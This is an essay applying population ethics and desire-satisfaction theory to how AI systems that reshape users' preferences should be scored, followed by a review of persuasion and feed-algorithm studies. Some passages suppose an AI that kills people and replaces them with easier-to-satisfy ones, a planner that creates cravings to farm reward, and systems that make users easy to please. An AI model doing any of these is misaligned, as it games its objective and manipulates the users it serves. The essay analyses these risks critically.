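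### What this means for preference types

Broome's formula gives different kinds of answer depending on whether a system changes who exists or how many people exist.

Parfit's non-identity problem starts from the fact that none of us would have existed if our parents had conceived at a different time. A policy that affects how people live therefore affects which people are born. The Uehiro Centre gives the example of a climate policy that makes future generations 10% better off. Almost none of the people who enjoy the better climate would have existed without the policy, so it hasn't made them better off than they would have been. On a strict person-affecting view, nothing counts in the policy's favour, although it seems obviously good.

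The Uehiro Centre's discussion also gives a simpler version of the argument. Juan exists with a wellbeing of 7, and we must add either Sherry at 5 or Jim at 1. If adding either person is neutral, we seem to have no reason to choose Sherry over Jim, yet surely we should.

Broome's formula handles these cases easily. Suppose systems S and T from the 100-user example each shape the next generation of 100 people. Each system produces the same mix of types as in that example, with the same welfare levels, but welfare is now measured over a lifetime and nobody born under T would have existed under S. The values are $600-100\nu$ for S and $800-100\nu$ for T. T leads by 200 whatever the neutral level $\nu$ is, because $\nu$ cancels.

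But T's lead still depends on where we put E's welfare scale, just as it did when the same people changed their minds. So if the number of people is fixed, the neutral level is irrelevant and the result depends entirely on how well off an E is compared with an H. We can't get that comparison from Broome's population theory because, as Rabinowicz notes, the theory assumes throughout that we can measure everyone's welfare on a common scale. Broome argued in 1993 that preferences can't provide such a scale.

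Now suppose system S leaves 100 existing H people at a welfare of 6. Another system, U, lowers them to 5 but leads to the birth of 50 more people, all of type E, each with a welfare of 5.

| | System S | System U |
|---|---|---|
| Existing-user score | 600 | 500 |
| Resulting-population score | 600 | 750 |
| Broome's formula | 600 − 100ν | 750 − 150ν |

By Broome's formula, U is better if the neutral level is below 3 and worse if it is above 3. The resulting-population score is the same formula with the neutral level set at 0. Designers who use this score have therefore set the neutral level at the zero of their satisfaction scale, probably without realising it. Their conclusion about how many people there should be would then depend on whether their survey scores people from 1 to 5 or from −2 to 2.

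Uncertainty about types makes this harder. If we add a constant $k$ to the welfare of every E person, U is better whenever $\nu$ is below $3+k$. Underestimating the welfare of E people by 2 would therefore have the same effect as setting the neutral level 2 too high. Even designers who knew exactly how good a life must be to improve the world wouldn't know where that level falls on E's scale.

The two sums also include different people. The resulting-population score counts whoever exists after the system has had its effect. Broome counts what he calls the timeless population, everyone who exists at some time in history, so a person who dies early stays in the sum with a lower lifetime welfare. This partly answers DanielLC's worry about an AI that kills people and replaces them with others who are easier to satisfy. Suppose the AI kills someone, reducing the worth of their life from 6 to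 3, and creates a replacement whose life is worth 6. The resulting-population score shows no loss. Broome's formula subtracts 3 for the victim and adds $6-\nu$ for the replacement, so the killing makes the world worse if $\nu$ is above 3. If $\nu$ is 2, the killing still counts as an improvement, and anyone who finds that intolerable will need a separate rule against killing.

### Rabinowicz's defence of the neutral range

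Rabinowicz thinks the greediness objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "neutral". A neutral change could leave the value of the world the same, in which case it certainly shouldn't cancel anything, or it could make the world neither better nor worse. Broome introduced the intuition in the second sense, and Rabinowicz sees no reason why such changes shouldn't cancel losses that occur with them.

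This seems right as a defence of the neutral range, but it doesn't support the existing-user score. Rabinowicz accepts that added people can count against other values and that we can't ignore them when we evaluate the whole outcome. A designer who adopted his view would still have to find out how many people each system adds and how well they live.

Rabinowicz also argues that Broome's own theory does no better in large cases. Imagine that Adam has a wellbeing of 30 and Eve has 40. A catastrophe would reduce them both to 3 but also add 100 people at 3. If the neutral level is 1, the world is worth 68 without the catastrophe and 204 with it. If the neutral level is 3, the figures are 64 and 0. If the level is vague between 1 and 3, it is indeterminate whether the catastrophe is bad. Rabinowicz doesn't see why this is easier to believe than that the two outcomes are incommensurate. Broome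 concedes in *Weighing Lives* that choosing in practice is just as hard either way.

Broome also objects that incommensurability looks ad hoc here. Sartre's student must choose between the different values of family and country, but A and B involve the same value, and B just has more of it. Rabinowicz answers that "better" means we are required to prefer one thing to another. Sometimes no particular preference is required, and two people may reasonably have opposite ones. With a neutral range from 2 to 7, someone who ranks worlds by a neutral level of 4 will prefer D to A, while someone who uses 7 will prefer A to D, and neither is making a mistake.

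Broome also made a more technical argument that vague boundaries leave no room for a neutral range. It relies on the principle that if it is indeterminate whether A is better than B, it is also indeterminate whether B is better than A. Rabinowicz cites a counterexample from the philosopher Erik Carlson, in which two philosophers are equally good in every respect except that one is also a skilled speaker, and it is unclear whether speaking well is part of being a good philosopher. It is then indeterminate whether the speaker is the better philosopher, but the other is definitely not better. Broome added a footnote recognising the strength of the criticism as his book was going to press.

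If Rabinowicz is right, two teams of designers could choose different neutral levels, rank S and U in opposite ways, and both be reasonable. On Broome's view, only one ranking is correct, even if it is indeterminate which one. Either way, a company would have some freedom to pick the neutral level that favoured its product.

The sadistic conclusion remains a problem for a neutral range that includes lives worth living, but Rabinowicz suggests a way to avoid it. There may be a range of lives that are neither better nor worse for the people who lead them than never existing. If only those lives are neutral for the world, then adding good lives is always better than adding bad ones. This also avoids the repugnant conclusion, because the whole range separates lives worth living from lives worth not living. Rabinowicz (2022) develops this version in *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with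 Incommensurable Lives*, though his chapter *Getting Personal* also discusses its worrying implications for his theory. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates* finds that every view in the wider family, whether it uses neutral levels or neutral ranges, implies at least one implausible discontinuity.

This repair is also far from Narveson's slogan, because it implies that anyone whose life was clearly worth living would make the world better by existing. Designers would therefore have to count most newcomers in a system's favour.

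### Reasons instead of goodness

Broome allows that the intuition might survive as a claim about what we ought to do rather than about which worlds are better. A couple might do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. Similarly, he suggests that we may have no moral responsibility towards population and may be entitled to ignore our effects on it, even if they are very good or very bad.

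The philosopher Johann Frick develops a related idea in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020). He compares creating people to making promises. If you have promised to help a friend move house, you have a reason to help, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Frick thinks our reasons to make people's lives go well are similarly conditional on those people existing. If a child is going to exist, we have strong reasons to see that she does well, but the happiness she would have is no reason to create her.

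Frick's view gives plausible answers about the four worlds. We have no reason to move from A to B or C, but if the third person is going to exist, we should choose C over B. We should also choose A over D, because D harms someone for the sake of a person we had no reason to create. Broome's argument about goodness doesn't refute Frick, because Frick isn't defending the claim that adding people leaves the world equally good.

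But such a view has trouble when there are more than two options. We may choose either A or B when those are the only options, but we should choose D over B and A over D. If all three are available and we rule out every option that loses to another, only A is left. B was permissible when the only alternative was A, but adding D makes it wrong, even though nobody will choose D. Thornley notes in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* that person-affecting views of this kind usually need an extra rule for choices among three or more options. A defender may accept that adding D makes B wrong, since what we owe someone could well depend on what else we could have done for her.

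Thornley also explains why people find person-affecting views attractive. Suppose giving \$4,500 to the Against Malaria Foundation would save a child, who would live another 70 good years. Giving the same sum to the Nuclear Threat Initiative would raise humanity's chance of surviving the century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would mean a hundred quadrillion more lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 700 years of life in expectation. A view that adds up welfare favours the second donation, even though the child already exists and nearly all the people the second donation would benefit might never exist.

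Person-affecting views differ over who is "extra", Thornley's word for people whose welfare doesn't count in the normal way. Presentists treat everyone who doesn't exist yet as extra, and the existing-user score does the same. Necessitarians treat someone as extra only if her existence depends on our choice. They would count any future user who will be born whichever system designers release, which improves on the existing-user score. But a popular system affects when people meet and have children, and after a few generations hardly anyone alive would have existed under the alternative. Necessitarians would treat nearly all of these people as extra too.

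Some views avoid this by pairing up different people. Thornley describes a choice between creating Healthy, whose life would be worth 100, and Unhealthy, whose life would be worth 1. Narrow views let us create either, because they are different people and both are extra. Wide views treat the two as counterparts and require us to create Healthy. That is the right answer, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, because it isn't better for anyone that Healthy exists instead of Unhealthy. A designer who wanted to pair a future H with a future E would also have to know which of them was better off, so a wide view needs the same comparison across types as Broome's formula.

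### Thornley's fission problem

Thornley's own objection uses cases of fission, in which one person divides into two. Parfit used such cases to test ideas about personal identity. If a machine turned a woman into two people, each of whom remembered her life, loved her children and carried on with her plans, would those two count as added people?

According to Thornley, person-affecting views either have fission versions of their rivals' problems or turn out not to be very person-affecting. We can see how this might happen in the woman's case. If we say that neither of the two people is extra, because each carries on her life, we have to count the welfare of both in full. We might then have to divide her into thousands of people with lives barely worth living, as long as their total welfare was high enough, which looks like another repugnant conclusion. If we say that both are extra, we give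 no positive weight to two good lives that contain everything she would have wanted from her own survival, which doesn't seem to show much concern for her.

Defenders could reply that nobody can divide people, and that our judgements about such strange cases are unreliable. But their view was supposed to be attractive because it takes persons seriously, so it is fair to ask what it implies when it is unclear who is who. Thornley also has some sympathy for a more direct argument. On person-affecting views, what we ought to do can depend on whether one person is the same as another. If we can only stipulate answers to such questions, not discover them, our obligations shouldn't depend on the answers.

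Thornley argues in a companion paper that fission is also a problem for theories with a neutral level, so the objection doesn't show that Broome is right. Broome's formula subtracts $\nu$ once for each person, so its result for the machine depends on whether we count one woman, two or three.

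## Whether satisfying a newly created desire benefits anyone

Most of the changes an AI system causes are in people who already exist. If a video service gets a woman to like short clips, it gives her a new desire but adds nobody to the population, so Broome's neutral level doesn't apply to her. But just as Broome asked whether it is good that a new person exists, we can ask whether it is good that her new desire exists and is satisfied.

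John Rawls objected that desire-based utilitarians must be ready to give up their attachments and loyalties whenever different ones would bring more satisfaction. In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry replied by adapting Narveson's slogan about happy people to desires. He suggested that people who value desire satisfaction could be "in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires". In his view, the good thing is to get what one actually wants, and someone who swaps her wants for easier ones hasn't done that.

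Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, distinguishes two versions of preference-satisfaction theory. On the proactive version, a person benefits from acquiring a new desire that is satisfied. On the reactive version, she can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires she already has. A benefit here is an increase in lifetime well-being, which Dietz measures as the number of satisfied desires minus the number of frustrated ones, leaving aside their strength. The existing-user score fits the reactive version, and the resulting-population score fits the proactive one.

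### New hobbies and a red tree

Introducing a friend to a hobby or a dish that she comes to love seems good for her. A person who cares about almost nothing also seems to be missing something, even if she gets the little she wants. Dietz adds that a newborn, a carefree teenager and a heartbroken lover may have no serious desires about the next forty years, so if only existing desires counted, it would be hard to explain why dying now would be so bad for them.

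Other cases favour the reactive version. The philosopher Christoph Fehige imagines that Kate takes a pill that makes her want the tree closest to the Sydney Opera House to be red, and that we paint it red. He asks whether we have done her a favour. The philosopher Connie Rosati holds that what is good for a person must suit her. If hypnosis or indoctrination makes someone care about new things, Rosati says, she "has been made to fit them".

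These cases differ in more than whether the desire is new. The friend enjoys her new dish, while nothing suggests that Kate enjoys the tree. If Kate delighted in seeing it every morning, the pill would seem more like a present. A hedonist can therefore explain both reactions without any view about new desires, so the cases are weaker evidence than they first appear.

Derek Parfit's addiction case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), explicitly excludes pleasure. Somebody injects you with a drug that makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the dose is pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes painful if you have to wait more than an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug. You would rather not be an addict, and you will always regret having become one, but both feelings are much weaker than the craving.

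Suppose the craving has a weight of 10 each morning and the wish not to be an addict has a weight of 2 each day. Over a year, the drug adds 3,650 in satisfied desire and 730 in frustrated desire, so on a theory that adds up desires, it is a net benefit of 2,920. Parfit thought this was wrong and suggested going by "global" preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. On this view, the drug is bad for you because you prefer the life without it, however many cravings it lets you satisfy.

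Designers could apply this idea to apps. If a user opens an app forty times a day but wishes she had never installed it, her global preference counts against the app, even though her clicks don't reveal that preference. But the idea works in the addiction example only because the addict's global preference stays the same. If the drug also made her glad to be an addict, the idea would give no clear answer.

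### Fehige's view

Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, other things being equal, and that a frustrated preference is worse than none. This view, which he calls antifrustrationism, explains why the pill did not benefit Kate and why, once she has the wish, it is better for her that the tree is red.

The table shows how changing a single want would affect a system's score on three views. On the first, a satisfied want counts as 1 and a frustrated one as −1. On Fehige's view, a satisfied want counts as 0 and a frustrated one as −1. On both views, only the wants the user ends up with count. The third view, in the last column, uses the same values as the first but applies them to the wants she had at deployment.

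| What the system does | Satisfied minus frustrated | Fehige's view | Wants at deployment only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a want and meets it | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Creates a want and doesn't meet it | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Meets an unmet want she already has | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| Removes an unmet want | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Removes a want that she was satisfying | −1 | 0 | 0 |

On Fehige's view, creating a desire and satisfying it benefits no one, but creating a desire that goes unsatisfied does harm. If a company gives 100 people a taste for a new series and 95 of them get to watch it, the score is −5, one point lost for each person who doesn't. Scoring this way would count against a good deal of advertising.

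Fehige's view treats systems that remove wants much more favorably. Removing an unmet want is worth as much as meeting it, and is often easier. A system that talked its users out of every unfulfilled ambition would get the highest possible score. So a system can't inflate its score by creating desires and satisfying them, but it can still do so by making people easy to please. A defender could keep counting a want after the system has removed it. The system would then gain nothing by removing it, but an unfulfilled ambition that someone had at fifteen would count against them for life, even if they no longer had it.

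Dietz also objects that antifrustrationism is very pessimistic, since it implies that even a perfectly satisfied life is no better for a person than never having been born, and that a single unmet desire makes it worse. Fehige accepts this. Dietz's other objection is that antifrustrationism doesn't capture the reactive idea, because it tells us to avoid frustration whether or not we care about avoiding it, much as a hedonist might tell us to avoid pain, whereas Barry's idea was to start from what the person wants. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing future suffering, considers Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug the most interesting of Fehige's critics, and has suggested that someone write a paper defending Fehige.

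### Dietz's search for a reactive theory

Dietz thinks any acceptable theory has to get two cases right. In the first, a hypnotist has already made a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Owning the book would now benefit her, even if the hypnosis did not. In the second, a bystander knows the hypnotist is going to create this desire and can't prevent it, but he can order the book today so that it arrives by the time she wants it. Ordering it benefits her too, although she doesn't want the book yet.

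These judgements are hard to combine with the reactive version. If satisfying the new desire benefits her, creating and satisfying it seems to leave her better off than before. Dietz tries several ways of avoiding this conclusion.

We could exclude desires with bad causes, such as hypnosis or an infomercial. But the theory would then imply that owning the book never benefits the woman, even after she has come to want it. It would also still count creating and satisfying a desire as a gain when the desire has a respectable cause, so it would be proactive about those desires.

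We could exclude merely possible desires by judging every possible life by the desires the person has in the actual world. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a book and then buys it for her. She actually wants the book, so buying it benefits her. The hypnosis doesn't, because if he had bought the book without hypnotising her, she would have had the same book, judged by the same actual desire. But this implies that he would have benefited her in that case too, even though she wouldn't have wanted the book.

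The version that excludes future desires implies that the book can benefit her tomorrow but not today. It gives the wrong answer about the bystander. It also implies that saving for your old age does you no good if you don't yet care about it.

Perhaps we should idealise, counting only the desires a person would endorse after careful, informed reflection. If we consult only her present self, we again exclude future desires. If we also consult her later self, that self has the new desire and may well endorse it.

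Dietz's last attempt makes the answer depend on who is evaluating and when. From an evaluator's point of view at a given time, satisfying a desire benefits someone only if the desire's existence doesn't depend on what the evaluator does at that time. So the hypnotist can't count satisfying the new desire as a benefit when he decides whether to create it, but the bystander can, and so can the hypnotist the next day, when the desire exists whatever he does.

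This version gives the right answers about both buyers, but it makes her lifetime well-being depend on who is evaluating it and when. The bystander must think that the hypnosis made her better off, and so must the hypnotist when he looks back. If she has no control over the hypnosis, she should welcome it in advance as a benefit to herself, even though the hypnotist can't regard it as one.

Giving credit only for satisfying desires that exist whatever the system does would make a poor reward for an AI system. Suppose a system creates a craving on day 1 and feeds it on each of the next 99 days. It gets no credit on day 1, but on every later day the craving exists whatever the system does that day, so feeding it earns 1 point. A system that plans ahead to maximize its total score can therefore gain 99 points by creating the craving. The designers could prevent this by judging all 100 days from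 the standpoint of day 1, but then the system would have no reason to satisfy the craving even once users really had it.

### Prudence without welfare

The philosopher Dale Dorsey concedes that gaining a new desire and having it satisfied makes a person better off, but he denies that she has a reason to acquire such desires for her own sake. In one of his cases, a man can pursue his dream of Olympic success, with mixed results, or take a pill that makes him content with being a competent shuffleboard player. Dorsey accepts that the pill would make the man better off, but he thinks that taking it would be a mistake and that being content with shuffleboard would be a terrible tragedy.

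Dietz replies that if this would be a tragedy for the man, it is presumably because he would be worse off. So the case doesn't show that it can be prudent to choose the worse life. It is another instance of the reactive intuition, and we still have no good theory to support it.

Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change…*, disagrees with Dorsey. He thinks it is just as good for a person to change her desires to fit the world as to change the world to fit her desires. Dorsey's main example is Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She could take the final tests, which she would pass, or take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Heathwood suspects that our reaction to the case depends on irrelevant details: we dislike mind-altering pills, she has had the ambition for years, and being an astronaut sounds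 like a greater achievement.

So Heathwood removes these details. Riesen has to paint his house white or grey. He prefers white, but if he thought about it for longer, he would come to prefer grey, and he will be happy for ever with whichever he picks. If a desire can't support an action that creates it, Riesen would be making a mistake by thinking for longer. Heathwood rightly finds this implausible. But it doesn't follow that the same is true of Faith, because the new example also removes any commitment to the existing desire. Riesen presumably doesn't mind whether he goes on preferring white, whereas people with a great ambition usually don't want to lose it.

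His other case is harder to answer. Steven is severely depressed and lives in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Two drugs would cure him equally well, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He doesn't care now about the weather, or about whether he will later like it. He should obviously take the drug that makes him like the cold. A theory that ignores every desire his choice creates can't explain why.

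This counts against complete neutrality about new desires, but not against Fehige's view. He holds that the first drug creates a satisfied desire, which is neutral, and the second creates a frustrated one, which is bad. In population ethics, many people similarly think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones.

### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Somebody offers him a pill that would replace these desires with a taste for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He knows the pill would raise his lifetime satisfaction.

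Michael St. Jules changes the example to make the new life less off-putting. After taking the pill, Arneson wants only to learn about the world, and he spends his days happily reading science. He leaves Sam, drops his friends and gives up his career. His life would have been satisfying, enjoyable and meaningful without the pill, but he does even better with it on every general measure of satisfaction or happiness, and he is under no illusions.

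St. Jules thinks that if Arneson would rather keep his attachments, taking the pill could be worse for him, because it is worse according to the attitudes he has now and would keep without it. The attitudes that would favor the pill would exist only if he took it, so refusing it leaves nobody's wishes unmet.

The obvious reply is that people are often wrong about their own good. A man of thirty who doesn't care about his pension may regret it at seventy. St. Jules answers that the younger man is neglecting desires he will have anyway, and Arneson isn't. The distinction is good but less useful when preferences have already partly changed. If users are coming to prefer short clips, a system may only bring forward a desire that most of them would have had within a year.

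Other replies accept that the pill would be better for Arneson but give other reasons not to force it on him. We might have a duty not to manipulate people, or manipulation might undermine trust. St. Jules agrees that these reasons matter in practice, but he finds it odd to have a duty that protects Arneson from something good for him. A duty that applies only to our own conduct also wouldn't explain why we should stop somebody else from slipping him the pill.

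The result is no better if lives with such different attitudes cannot be compared. Arneson himself concluded that if a friend swallowed the pill by accident, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. We would then have no reason, as far as his welfare was concerned, to stop him from taking it.

St. Jules appeals to the "Platinum Rule", which tells us to treat others as they would have us treat them. A commenter asked him at what time their wishes count. If the rule means their wishes when we act, we would have to ignore changes of mind we can foresee. If it means the wishes they would have over their lives if we did nothing, the rule fails when Arneson is about to swallow the pill, mistaking it for a sweet. If we do nothing, he will be glad for the rest of his life that he took it, so the rule gives us little reason to warn him. St. Jules said he wasn't fully committed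 to the rule.

St. Jules's view also would not forbid every such pill. Another commenter described a bisexual person who generally prefers relationships with the opposite sex but deeply loves a same-sex partner. That person might well take a pill to remove the unmet preference. St. Jules has no objection if the person already cares about being more satisfied, because the pill then serves a desire that exists before the person takes it, like a wine course for someone who wants to learn about wine.

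Parfit's global preferences don't settle Arneson's case, because Arneson prefers a life with Sam before the pill and a life of reading afterwards. The same problem arises with Paul the artist and Paul the banker. Fehige's view doesn't protect Arneson either, because on that view the pill is an improvement if he has fewer unmet wants as a reader than as a husband.

### How much of the person remains

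Perhaps the pill is bad for Arneson because he wouldn't fully survive it. The philosopher Richard Chappell suggested in the same discussion that the more someone manipulates your values, the less the future person is you. A gain in welfare has to be large enough to make up for this loss of identity.

Suppose the rest of Arneson's life would be worth 100 without the pill and 130 with it. If he values the life with the pill in proportion to how much of him remains after taking it, and 70% remains, then that life is worth only 91 to him and he should refuse the pill. He should accept it if more than about 77% remains.

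Nobody knows how to measure such percentages. The proposal could also discount ordinary ageing, because a student of twenty may have less in common with herself at sixty than Arneson has with the reader. Chappell thinks outside manipulation usually disrupts a person's psychology more than natural development does. That would help separate the two, but there are exceptions, such as a religious conversion that transforms somebody in a week without any manipulation.

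A commenter went further and claimed that the pill would produce a completely different person with access to Arneson's memories. In that case, taking it is like killing one man and creating another, and population ethics applies literally. If Arneson's life up to now is worth 40, then by Broome's formula the world is worth $140-\nu$ without the pill and $(40-\nu)+(130-\nu)=170-2\nu$ with it. The pill is an improvement only if the neutral level $\nu$ is below 30. If Arneson survives, the formula subtracts $\nu$ once whether or not he takes the pill, so the pill is better by 30.

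St. Jules replies that we can change a man's most important preference without changing his memories, personality or intelligence. People fall in and out of love without becoming somebody else. This seems right, and it limits how far designers can rely on identity, which may protect people from Arneson's pill but offers almost no protection from an ordinary recommender. A user who moves from documentaries to short clips is still the same person, or 99% the same, so a gain in satisfaction of little more than 1% would be enough to justify the change.

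### Broome's argument with desires in place of people

Dietz suggests that people drawn to the reactive version should look to population ethics for better theories. St. Jules does this by applying the rules of person-affecting views to each preference instead of each person. But if creating desires is so similar to creating people, Broome's three-outcome argument against neutrality about creating people may also work against neutrality about creating desires.

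Suppose Mina cares about her friends and her garden, and an assistant could also give her a love of opera. The numbers are scores from 0 to 10 for how well she satisfies each desire, on a scale she would accept once she had all three.

| Outcome | Friends | Garden | Opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | – |
| B | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 6 |

At most one level of satisfaction can be neutral, meaning that acquiring the new desire at that level leaves her life exactly as good as before. If 3 and 6 were both neutral, B and C would be equally good, but C is better because an opera lover is better off with more opera. This part of the argument carries over.

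Fehige escapes the contradiction because he has only one such level, at the top. In effect, he uses Broome's formula with desires in place of people and $\nu=10$, so acquiring a love of opera that is satisfied at 6 makes Mina's life worse by 4. If a half-satisfied desire makes her life neither better nor worse, the proactive version corresponds to $\nu=5$, and she gains 1. The lower level has a problem familiar from Parfit's repugnant conclusion. A thousand passing whims satisfied at 5.1 add 100 to her life, ten times as much as two deep attachments satisfied perfectly. Weighting desires by their strength would help, but it would also give great weight to the very strong desires that Parfit's drug creates.

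Barry's followers could say instead that A and B are incommensurate, but then Broome's greediness objection applies. D is better than B, since a woman with all three desires would choose it. This ranking is easier to accept than the one in Broome's version, where one person loses and another gains. If B is no worse than A, then D is no worse than A either, even though Mina's friendships have suffered. An assistant could therefore damage an existing attachment and make up for it with a new desire, which is the kind of exchange Barry wanted neutrality to rule out.

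But the argument works only if a single ranking covers all of Mina's possible lives. By the desires she has in A, D is worse than B, because she sees less of her friends and doesn't care about opera. Only a Mina who loves opera prefers D. Someone who thinks that each set of desires gives its own ranking, and that no further ranking overrides these, can reject the step from B to D. They must then accept, as Dietz identified, that how well her life goes depends on the point of view.

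Mina's earlier wishes can also block the argument. A person who doesn't exist has no view about whether to exist, but Mina may have a view about becoming an opera lover. If she dreads it, and we still count her wish to avoid it after she has lost that wish, B may already be worse than A. D can then be better than B but still worse than A. If she has always wished she could enjoy opera, B may be better than A even at 3. The argument works in full only if she has no view either way. That may be common, since few people have considered whether they would like to become fond of short clips.

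Mina exists in every outcome, which also weakens the case for being neutral about new desires. One reason for neutrality about adding people is that nobody is worse off if we don't add them, but Mina might be worse off without opera. So someone who holds the person-affecting view about new people can consistently think that new desires are good for the people who acquire them.

Desires are also much harder to count than people. Mina's love of opera might be one desire, or two, one for Verdi and one for Wagner. If each desire is satisfied at 6 and the neutral level is 5, her love of opera adds 1 to the value of her life when counted as one desire and 2 when counted as two. A company that used such a formula could raise its score by splitting one question in its user survey into two.

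## Evidence that deployed AI systems change what people want

If an AI system never changed anyone's preferences, the existing-user and resulting-population scores could differ only when people joined or left. How much the choice between them matters in practice therefore depends on how much real systems change people's preferences.

The scores require a person's preferences as a ranking of outcomes, which experiments rarely measure. Some experiments measure beliefs about facts, and many measure attitudes, such as how strongly someone supports a policy. Others record a choice, such as a donation. Any of these can change while a person's underlying preferences stay the same, as when someone switches products after learning a fact about one of them.

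### How often answers change on their own

People also give different answers to the same question when nobody has tried to influence them. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, participants departed from their usual answer about the same pair of patients 6–20% of the time. A before-and-after comparison would show more change, because either of the two answers can be the unusual one. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being unusual, the two will differ 18% of the time. The same arithmetic gives 11–32% for the study's full range.

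Suppose a company asks 100 users whether they prefer documentaries or short clips, releases a new version of its app, and asks them again a month later. Even if 18 give a different answer, the release may not have changed anyone's mind. If the company looks only at users who first chose documentaries, every switch it sees will be towards clips.

A randomised trial solves most of this problem. Researchers randomly assign people to use the system or not, so random changes in people's answers affect both groups alike and roughly cancel out when the groups' averages are compared. But researchers can't tell from the trial which individuals the system changed. The control group also has to answer the same questions at the same times, because answering may itself change people. About half of the participants in the kidney study belonged to groups that relied on fewer factors as the sessions went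 on, and Keswani and colleagues think larger changes are likely over longer periods.

### Persuasion in conversation

Chatbots can change attitudes substantially in 15 minutes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four randomised experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Compared with that group, AI persuaders raised agreement by about 14 points, elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8, and ordinary people by 5.

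The AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people were bad at spotting false ones. Much of the change in attitude may therefore come from changed beliefs. Anyone who counts only informed preferences would have to ask what these people would think after a fact-check.

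In a September 2026 follow-up, typically ten months later, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated their policies again.

| | Effect right after the conversation | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not detectable) |

Given the margin of error, the AI's remaining effect is between 0.4 and 3.3 points. So designers who use the resulting-population score also have to decide when to measure that population. They would find a large shift on the evening of the conversation but very little by the following summer.

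The fourth experiment measured a choice by giving people £1 and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered them another £1 four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The conversations may have prompted people to give at the time without making them care more about children abroad.

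Participants also rated how strong their partner's arguments were and how much they had learned, but someone can find an argument strong without being glad that it changed them. The study therefore doesn't show whether participants endorsed the change.

Some effects on beliefs last longer. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and others in which short AI dialogues reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer work by Costello's group in which chatbots persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories. So a chatbot can push people in either direction, at least in what they believe.

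Moral judgements are closer to preferences because they depend less on facts. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tracked people's ratings of how immoral certain acts were, and how much punishment the acts deserved, after a persuasive chatbot had argued for a stricter or more lenient view. The ratings shifted, and the paper calls the change lasting. Hackenburg and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about the word "lasting", because an effect can lose most of its size and still be detectable after ten months.

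*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) measured how people rank their values, which comes closer still to a preference type. A conversation of at most ten minutes shifted people's reported priorities towards values with a personal focus by 0.37–0.51 standard deviations, compared with a control condition that had AI content but no conversation. (A shift of 0.4 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 66% of it.) The effect had receded by the next task, and some of it may have come from the extra time to reflect, which the design couldn't separate from the conversation itself.

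A temporary shift in a user's values can still mislead an assistant that learns about her from their chats. If it updates its estimate of her values right after each conversation, it will learn values that last only a few minutes and may then act on them for weeks.

### Switching a feed on and off

Feeds usually don't promote a particular view, but people see them every day. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users of X, formerly Twitter, to use one of two feeds for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The algorithmic feed chooses and orders posts for each user. The chronological feed shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The researchers assigned the feeds at random, and 4,965 people completed the study.

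The results depended on which feed people had used before. The table shows the effect of switching feeds, in percentage points, compared with people who kept the same feed.

| | Algorithm switched on (1,206 people) | Algorithm switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | +7.4 | −0.8 |
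| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second is. Overall, switching the algorithm on made people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. It had no detectable effect on which party they identified with, how hostile they felt towards the other side, or their wellbeing.

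Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people find conservative activists through the algorithm, follow them, and keep following them after switching it off. After the switch to the algorithmic feed, people's chronological feeds would have contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who never switched. But users had chosen their original feeds themselves, so the two groups may also differ in ways that made one easier to influence.

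To limit a system's influence by comparing users with what they would have been like without it, a company has to keep some new users off the algorithm from the start. Switching the algorithm off for some existing users and checking whether they change can miss earlier influence. On X, that test would have found no influence, because everyone it compared had already been exposed to the algorithm.

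The effects on X are small enough that the two scores may agree. In the example with 100 users of types H and E, the scores disagree only if system T converts more than 10 people, and the largest effect in the table is about 7 in 100. The margin in that example is invented, and seven weeks is a short time, but the comparison gives a sense of scale. When two systems serve existing users about equally well, even a few converts can make the scores disagree.

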